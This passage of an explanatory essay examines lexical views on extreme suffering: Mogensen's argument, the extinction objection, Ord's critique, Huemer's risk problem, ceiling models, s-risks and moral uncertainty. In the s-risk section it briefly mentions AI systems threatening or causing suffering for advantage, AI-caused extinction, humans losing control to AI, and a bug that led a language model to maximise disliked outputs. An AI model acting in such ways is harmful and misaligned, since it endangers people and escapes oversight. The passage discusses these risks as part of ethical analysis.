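If a tortured life is (−1, 0), it is still worse than any number of barely bad lives, but two superb lives outweigh it. Southan, summarizing Mogensen's paper, notes that rejecting the second premise leaves open the possibility that happy lives can outweigh tortured ones. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel develops a related theory in which a difference in what is deeply important takes priority only if it is large enough.

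Rejecting the second premise seems to be the least demanding option for someone who wants to keep the first. It still relies on lexicality, but here some goods outrank any amount of minor bads. It also affects how we weigh animals' lives against human ones. A cod can produce a million or more young, nearly all of which die before they can reproduce. Mogensen suggests that many such lives may fall just short of being worth living, because they are very short and end painfully. The number of these lives could easily make the world bad on balance if the second premise is true, but the best human lives might outweigh any number of them if it is false.

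### Whether extinction would be better

Mogensen thinks the conclusion's most serious drawback is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. If humanity survives, someone will almost certainly live a life below the threshold, and on this view, no amount of future happiness could then make adding future people an improvement.

Mogensen offers two qualifications. First, the threshold could be so extreme that we can't be confident any life will ever reach it, although he concedes that such versions may be mere curiosities. How unlikely such a life would have to be depends on how a lexical view handles risk, and a threshold that nobody ever reaches would give no guidance about present suffering. Second, a ranking of populations doesn't tell us what to do. Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have described reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on whether doing so makes the population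 better.

The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that Mogensen's conclusion compares tortured lives only with good ones. It leaves open how tortured lives compare with other bad things, such as killing, violated rights and frustrated preferences. Someone who accepts the conclusion could therefore think that violent extinction would be worse than survival. These other bad things need not arise if everyone chose not to have children.

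The Center also lists ways humanity's survival could reduce extreme suffering. Humans might one day abolish suffering in all sentient beings. If humans disappeared, other animals would go on suffering, and even if all sentient life ended, it might evolve again and suffer for hundreds of millions of years.

These replies make it quite uncertain whether any actual extinction would be an improvement. But they don't help with a hypothetical case in which all sentient life ends painlessly, voluntarily and permanently, and the alternative is a mostly wonderful future with some tortured lives in it. Unless the ending involves some other serious bad, a defender has to say the ending is better.

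The Center questions the intuition against this, citing Thomas Metzinger's suggestion that evolution has given us an "existence bias" that makes us favour continued existence in almost any circumstances. But evolution presumably shaped our horror of pain too, so we can't tell from an evolutionary explanation alone which reaction to trust.

Critics often make the extinction objection in a more violent form. R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that a negative utilitarian should destroy the world if doing so would cause less suffering than letting life continue. In a June 2016 response to the philosopher Toby Ord, Knutsson answers that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since it seems to allow painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people replace them. Utilitarians have various replies to such objections, and Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians can use the same ones.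 This is a fair answer to a classical utilitarian like Ord, but it won't persuade someone who rejects both theories.

### Ord's objections

Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) for friends in the effective altruism movement who found negative utilitarianism attractive. He distinguishes four versions of the view, and two of his best-known examples do not affect threshold views.

In one thought experiment, a utopia is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its people with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. Anyone who thinks only suffering counts has no reason to prevent this. In a second, we can prevent someone in the utopia from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, but only by reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes. Anyone who thinks no happiness can outweigh even the slightest suffering must prevent the prick. Someone with a lexical threshold can save the utopia in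 both cases.

Against the threshold version, Ord uses a sequence argument that runs from agony down to a pinprick and then up through increasing amounts of happiness. He concludes that its defenders must accept one of three things:

- a barely detectable increase in intensity makes suffering infinitely worse;
- one additional pinprick makes things infinitely worse;
- there is some tiny amount of value that no amount of happiness could add to the world.

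Knutsson objects that defenders of value lexicality do not have to call anything "infinitely worse", and that the boundary can be vague. He also suggests that the value of happiness may have an upper limit, as in the shrinking-value model.

Knutsson is unsure whether Ord's third option covers this suggestion, but it appears to, because once the value of the world's happiness is within half a unit of the ceiling, no further happiness can add a whole unit. Accepting the ceiling is therefore one way of accepting the third option, which Ord finds very unintuitive. Ord still allows that someone might accept one of the three options if they had to, and he considers them less bad than the problems with the two simpler views.

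Ord puts more weight on the objection that negative utilitarianism can make everyone worse off. People go to the gym or sprint for a bus because they think the benefit is worth the discomfort. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Someone who gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness must say this exchange makes things worse. Knutsson replies that the people in such examples may not really be suffering, or that the activity may prevent more suffering later, as exercise does.

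A threshold view is simpler to defend, because the discomfort of going to the gym is far below the threshold. The objection applies only when someone willingly accepts extreme suffering for the sake of later happiness. Even then, it doesn't apply to Mogensen's version, which is about how good or bad whole lives are. A person who endures a month of agony and then has fifty joyful years may have a good life overall, and this version gives no reason to regret that life. The objection is more serious for a lexical view about individual experiences, which may imply that nothing can outweigh the month of agony, even if the person would gladly go through it again.

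Ord also wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism, and he used this as evidence against it. Knutsson lists several who supported it or something close to it. One is Arrhenius, the critic of lexicality, who with Krister Bykvist said in 1995 that they belonged to the "negative utilitarian family". Vinding (2022), in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, adds that Ord's real target is the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, which many philosophers accept without being utilitarians. These replies counter Ord's argument from lack of support, but they don't show that a lexical view is true.

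### If nothing has positive value

All these arguments depend on the assumption that happiness is good in itself, which Knutsson had rejected by 2023. In his view, the best anyone can feel is undisturbed, and one experience feels better than another only because it contains less boredom, discomfort, loneliness or other disturbance. Making people happier is still worthwhile, because it means reducing these disturbances. But he thinks an empty world is the best possible one, so adding happy people to it would not improve it.

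One of his reasons is that a theory with only disturbances and their absence is simpler, since it needs fewer kinds of experience than a theory with positive, negative and neutral ones. He also finds "worse" easier to understand than "good", since he doesn't see what it would mean for something to be better than flawless.

Someone who accepts this doesn't need lexicality of bads over goods. If there are no goods, nothing can counterbalance any bad, not even a mild headache, so there is no threshold to find and Mogensen's proof is unnecessary.

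But Ord's utopia then becomes a problem for Knutsson again. If the people left with muzak and potatoes feel no boredom or regret, and nothing else is wrong with their lives, he has to say their world is no worse than the utopia was. Most people will find that very hard to believe. He acknowledges that the direct arguments for his view soon depend on what a person finds reasonable, and thinks the same is true of most moral views.

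The view that nothing has positive value also leaves open how to compare bad things, including whether extreme agony is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. Knutsson calls preventing extreme suffering the most important priority, but he does not think it overrides every other moral consideration.

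## Choosing causes under uncertainty

Donors usually choose between projects that make terrible suffering slightly more or less likely, rather than between outcomes that are guaranteed. A lexical ranking of outcomes does not determine how to compare such projects. Someone can be sure that torture is worse than any number of headaches and still not know whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of torture is worse than a million headaches.

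### Huemer's problem

Huemer argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that every way of applying lexicality to risky choices is unsatisfactory. Suppose an action would certainly make many people happy but might also cause someone to be tortured. A believer in lexicality could prioritize avoiding the torture over creating the happiness however small the risk, only if the torture is certain, or only if its probability exceeds some limit.

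If even the smallest risk of torture takes precedence over lesser values, lowering the probability of one torture by one in a billion is better than certain happiness for billions of people. Huemer gives an example about goods, in which an artistic masterpiece is better than any amount of modest improvement to ordinary lives. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if a donor pays for the training, so all charitable money would have to go to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. Lesser values would matter only when two actions carried exactly the same risk, which almost never happens because nearly every action changes the risk a little.

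If only certain torture takes precedence, the lexical part of the view has no practical use, since almost nothing is certain.

A limit seems more sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on how we divide up our actions. Suppose the limit is 1%, and two independent acts each have a 0.6% chance of causing torture. Each act is permitted if it does enough good. Together, though, they carry about a 1.2% chance of at least one torture, which is over the limit, so no amount of good can justify doing both. This conflicts with a principle that Huemer finds plausible: if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not you do the other, then it is appropriate to do both.

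One reply is to apply the limit to the combined risk of everything a person does. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, for people who think that punishing the innocent is always wrong. Suppose the limit is again 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. Over millions of convictions, they would still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the rule would forbid the whole system. It is also unclear whose actions to count. If each jury must count the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial. If jurors count only the risks they have taken themselves, defendants face different standards depending on their jurors' earlier service.

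Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual. Suppose no one may face more than a 10% risk of torture. This rule forbids an act with a 10.1% chance of torturing one person. But it could permit an act that picks one of ten groups of a million people at random and tortures everyone in it, because each person's risk is only 10%.

Huemer would rather give every reason a finite weight, so that a 1% chance of torture counts a hundredth as much as certain torture. This avoids the problem by abandoning lexicality, but it has its own trouble with small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism are "reckless" about creating good lives, meaning that a tiny chance of enough good lives can outweigh a large and certain benefit. The zero-tolerance rule is even more extreme, because a tiny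 chance of preventing just one torture is enough to outweigh that benefit.

### Putting a ceiling on lesser goods

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) answer critics like Huemer with orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Lee-Stronach's doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), sets out a detailed version of this approach using the shrinking-value model described earlier, in which the total value of a lesser good approaches a ceiling.

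In Lee-Stronach's example, a donor with $1,000 can save one life with mosquito nets or cure ten thousand mild headaches. Saving a life is worth 10, and curing any number of headaches is worth less than 10. If the nets are certain to work, the donor should save the life. If there is a 99% chance that they are defective, giving them has an expected value of 0.1. Curing the headaches is worth about 5, so the donor should cure them instead. This reasoning doesn't assign infinite value to anything or require the donor to ignore small probabilities.

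The model can also handle the two acts that each carry a 0.6% risk of torture. Suppose that torture counts −100, that happiness always counts for less than 1 in total, and that the world contains no happiness yet. A 1% chance of torture counts −1, so no amount of happiness can make up for it. Either act alone is worth doing, because it brings happiness worth 0.8 and a risk worth −0.6. Doing both is worse than doing neither, because the happiness is worth less than 1 and the risks are worth −1.2. This is consistent with Huemer's principle, because each act is worth doing only if we don't do the other.

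But in this model, extra happiness adds almost no value when there is already a great deal of it elsewhere. If the total includes all the happiness in the real world, a tiny risk of torture may again take precedence.

The alternative is to restart the count with each decision, but this brings back the problem of dividing up actions. Lee-Stronach points out that a donor could then make a gift more valuable just by paying in instalments, because the headaches cured by each instalment would count at full value. He also imagines that the donor who cured headaches receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count, curing more headaches is worth only about 0.001, so the donor should now try to save the life. Otherwise, the donor should cure headaches again.

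Lee-Stronach's solution is to count actions together when they affect the same competing claims. If one person remains at risk of malaria while the donor keeps curing other people's headaches, the neglect of that person accumulates. If a different person is now at risk, the count starts again. This works reasonably well for a donor with identifiable beneficiaries, but it is much harder to apply to the distant future, where our choices affect who will exist and there may be no particular person whose claim we keep neglecting. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) grant that a ceiling allows well-behaved trade-offs between trivial goods and risks to life, but argue against imposing one.

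### Why small risks need not mean a narrow focus

A defender of lexicality could instead accept that every risk of extreme suffering takes precedence, and argue that the practical results are less strange than Huemer suggests. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, takes roughly this approach, but warns against relying only on expected values when probabilities are unreliable.

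In one of Vinding's examples, we can help either a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely, or a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The expected number of beings capable of extreme suffering is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so the smaller beings take priority. Treating 10% as zero and 51% as certainty would wrongly favor the larger beings.

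For similar reasons, we shouldn't ignore suffering that looks mild. Severe depression may not be obvious from the outside, and a patient who wakes in excruciating pain during surgery can look unconscious. Vinding also thinks that people who get used to ignoring mild suffering may come to ignore worse suffering.

Huemer objects that almost all resources would go to a narrow range of projects. Vinding replies that the best use of the next donation differs from the best use of all of humanity's resources. As the most urgent projects receive the resources they need, others become more valuable. Reducing extreme suffering on a large scale also requires scientific knowledge, working political institutions and cooperation. Someone who ranks extreme suffering above mild suffering can still give equally high priority to preventing premature death or rights violations.

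These are good replies to the charge of narrowness, but they help less with the original objection, because Vinding's practical reasons for relieving mild suffering mostly depend on its connection with extreme suffering. If we knew that a billion people had only mild headaches, and that curing them would not affect extreme suffering, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing torture would still come first.

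### S-risks and extinction

Once we take small probabilities into account, the future matters a great deal because it may contain so many beings. This is why s-risks are a concern. They are risks of astronomical suffering, which would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. A future can involve an s-risk even if most of its inhabitants are happy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) describes several ways this could happen. A civilisation might force huge numbers of digital minds to work for it, and those minds might be able to suffer. Settlers might spread wildlife to other planets without protecting the animals from disease and predators. Cruel rulers might use advanced technology to torture people. AI systems with conflicting goals might threaten or cause suffering to gain an advantage, even if suffering was not itself one of their goals.

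Lexicality alone does not make s-risks the top priority, because people and animals already suffer extremely today. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that we should not focus on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks, but should also consider how likely they are, whether we can reduce them, and how many others are already trying. The talk suggests that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, but the 2023 guide describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction.

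Gloor wrote on this subject with Sotala in 2017 and published a fuller case in 2018. The 2018 piece concerns "downside-focused" views, which in practice recommend mainly making bad outcomes less likely. Lexical views can be downside-focused, but so can a view that gives extreme suffering a hundred or a thousand times the weight of the greatest happiness.

Gloor imagines that in 10% of possible futures life on Earth continues as it is now, and in another 10% space settlement leads to astronomical suffering. Turning all the Earth-bound futures into paradise would prevent far less suffering than making the futures with astronomical suffering one percentage point less likely.

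Preventing extinction looks much less promising on such views, because extinction would make space settlement, and the suffering it might bring, less likely. But most efforts to prevent extinction also prevent lesser catastrophes, after which survivors might rebuild with worse values or more conflict. Gloor estimated a roughly 80–93% chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay space settlement. He tentatively concluded that preventing such catastrophes might increase suffering overall. He also argued that people with downside-focused views should cooperate with others and not increase the risk of extinction.

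Extinction caused by AI is different, because the AI could go on to settle space and cause suffering without us. Gloor therefore thought that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, was probably good according to downside-focused views. His main worry was a near miss, in which an AI has almost the right goals. An AI with the goal of creating minds but a wrong definition of happiness could do more harm than one with no goals concerning minds. The 2023 guide gives a small real example, in which a bug caused an OpenAI language model to maximise the outputs people disliked when its trainers wanted it to minimise them.

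The guide gives near misses as one reason to doubt that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. Another is that aligned AI could give cruel people more power, or help well-meaning people spread life without preventing its suffering. Gloor had recognised similar dangers, and he was much more positive about alignment work that takes special care to avoid the worst failures.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it survives, there is a 2% chance of astronomical suffering. Extinction would prevent that suffering. One project would reduce the 2% chance, and another would make survival more likely.

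| | Chance of survival | Chance of s-risk if humanity survives | Total s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 80% | 2% | 1.60% |
| Safer survival | 80% | 1.9% | 1.52% |
| More likely survival | 81% | 2% | 1.62% |

Making survival safer lowers the total s-risk by 0.08 percentage points, while making survival one percentage point more likely raises it by 0.02. If no amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering, making survival safer is the better project.

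Someone who rejects lexicality might agree. Suppose extinction counts as 0 and a surviving future without astronomical suffering counts as 1. If a future with astronomical suffering counts as −1, making survival more likely is six times as valuable as making it safer. The safer-survival project becomes better if the bad future counts as anything below −9.

The result also assumes that raising the chance of survival leaves the 2% unchanged. But preventing a great war may make the world more cooperative as well as making survival more likely. In that case, a project to prevent war lowers the total s-risk if it brings the 2% below about 1.975%, and reduces it by more than the safer-survival project does if it brings the 2% below about 1.876%.

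Extinction may not prevent the suffering either. Suppose all extinction were caused by AI, and an AI that wiped out humanity had a 3% chance of causing astronomical suffering. Making survival more likely would then slightly reduce the total risk of such suffering. The safer-survival project could also backfire. If it is as likely to raise the 2% to 2.1% as to lower it to 1.9%, its expected benefit is zero.

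Finally, the example leaves out smaller-scale extreme suffering. A surviving civilisation might cause more of it, or might relieve animals that would otherwise go on suffering, so anyone applying a lexical view to each instance of extreme suffering would also need to estimate these effects.

Huemer's problem also applies here. Someone who ignores any change in risk below 1% would dismiss both projects, even though the total s-risk is above 1% and many such projects together could remove most of it.

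### Knutsson on imposing risk

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, Knutsson (2025) reaches similar priorities without relying on lexicality. He draws on the ethics of risk, the study of when it is acceptable to expose others to danger. He says the analysis is not merely an application of his doubts about positive value or of the idea that suffering is especially important.

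Knutsson thinks that imposing a risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is great, when those exposed have not consented, and when someone else decides or benefits. It is harder still when the benefit is pure, meaning that it does not reduce anything bad. For example, driving a little less carefully than usual puts pedestrians at risk, but it may be right if it gets an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain. Imposing the same risk to make someone else's pleasure more intense would be much harder to defend.

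Knutsson begins with personal disasters, such as serious illness, because we can often prevent them without creating much risk. For example, curing an older person's chronic joint pain or preventing the abuse of an animal that would exist anyway is unlikely to endanger anyone. He uses this work as a reference point for judging whether other projects are more important.

Because he has doubts about positive value, Knutsson does not think it would be a disaster if happy beings never existed. But he sets this opinion aside to consider what someone who disagrees should do. Large-scale space settlement could expose future beings to extreme suffering without their consent. The victims in a terrible future would probably not be the people who would have been happy in a good one, so they would bear a risk taken for someone else's benefit.

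Knutsson also warns that people who want to prevent extinction because of their own projects, or to avoid their own deaths, may expose later generations to great harm for their own benefit. He still counts the deaths involved in extinction as personal disasters, and ten billion deaths as worse than ten million, but he does not think extinction matters morally apart from its effects. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create happy lives should generally also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least not increase it.

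This argument can appeal to people who believe that enough happiness could outweigh torture, because they may still object to making strangers bear the risk. But it depends on what counts as imposing a risk. A person who prevents a pandemic makes future lives possible without directly harming anyone, and most people would not hold that person responsible for cruelty centuries later. Knutsson acknowledges that this boundary is unclear, especially for omissions, and suggests that failing to create someone may be less objectionable than exposing someone to harm.

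Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that other problems deserve the resources more. For instance, someone might think compassion requires helping those who are suffering now. Knutsson does not accept this as an objection to a strong focus on s-risks, but he thinks significant resources should also go to present suffering.

He therefore looks for projects that do both. One is to help victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which might discourage future aggressors. Whether this works depends on the war, since outside help could escalate it. Another is moral improvement, since compassion and a sense of fairness would make people care more about those who are worst off, and contentment and caution might weaken the drive to create ever more beings.

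### Moral uncertainty

The Center on Long-Term Risk's own work is narrower. Its 2023 guide lists technical research on preventing conflict between AI systems among its focus areas. Such conflict could cause enormous suffering, and the guide describes this research as more neglected than alignment.

The guide cites Knutsson's 2016 essay when it describes lexical views, but its case does not depend on them. One of its arguments is for people who are unsure which moral view is correct. Most moral views hold that severe suffering is bad, but they differ on what is good, so reducing s-risks may be a safe choice even for someone whose preferred view ranks another cause first.

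But people who agree that something is bad may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. A classical utilitarian may think s-risk work is useful but much less valuable than protecting a large, happy future. The guide considers the objection that we should first prevent extinction, so that our descendants have time to work out which moral view is right. It answers that s-risks are most likely in futures where people with ordinary human values have already lost control, perhaps to AI, and nobody could act on the answer. This weakens the objection, but our descendants might still learn something important in the futures where they keep control.

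Lexical views could distort this kind of reasoning. Suppose someone is 99% sure that enough happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, such as torture, and gives a 1% chance to the lexical view that no amount can. If they multiply each view's values by the probability that it is correct, the lexical view still decides almost everything, because a priority that overrides all others still does so when multiplied by 1%. They would then have to act as if happiness couldn't outweigh torture.

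The same method would give equal power to lexical views that few people concerned with suffering would accept. Huemer mentions Cardinal Newman's belief that a single venial sin is worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Under this method, a 1% chance that Newman was right would override all ordinary concern about torture. It is also hard to see how to compare Newman's priority with Knutsson's.

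The guide's appeal to broad agreement does not require this method. Gloor mentions another option, which is to imagine a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability. Representatives of a lexical view with a tenth of the seats could bargain for some work on s-risks but could not control the whole budget. The view's supporters would have to accept that some money will go to lesser goods while extreme suffering continues. That is a real concession for someone certain of the lexical view, but someone who gives it only a 10% chance has little reason to let it decide how all the money is spent.
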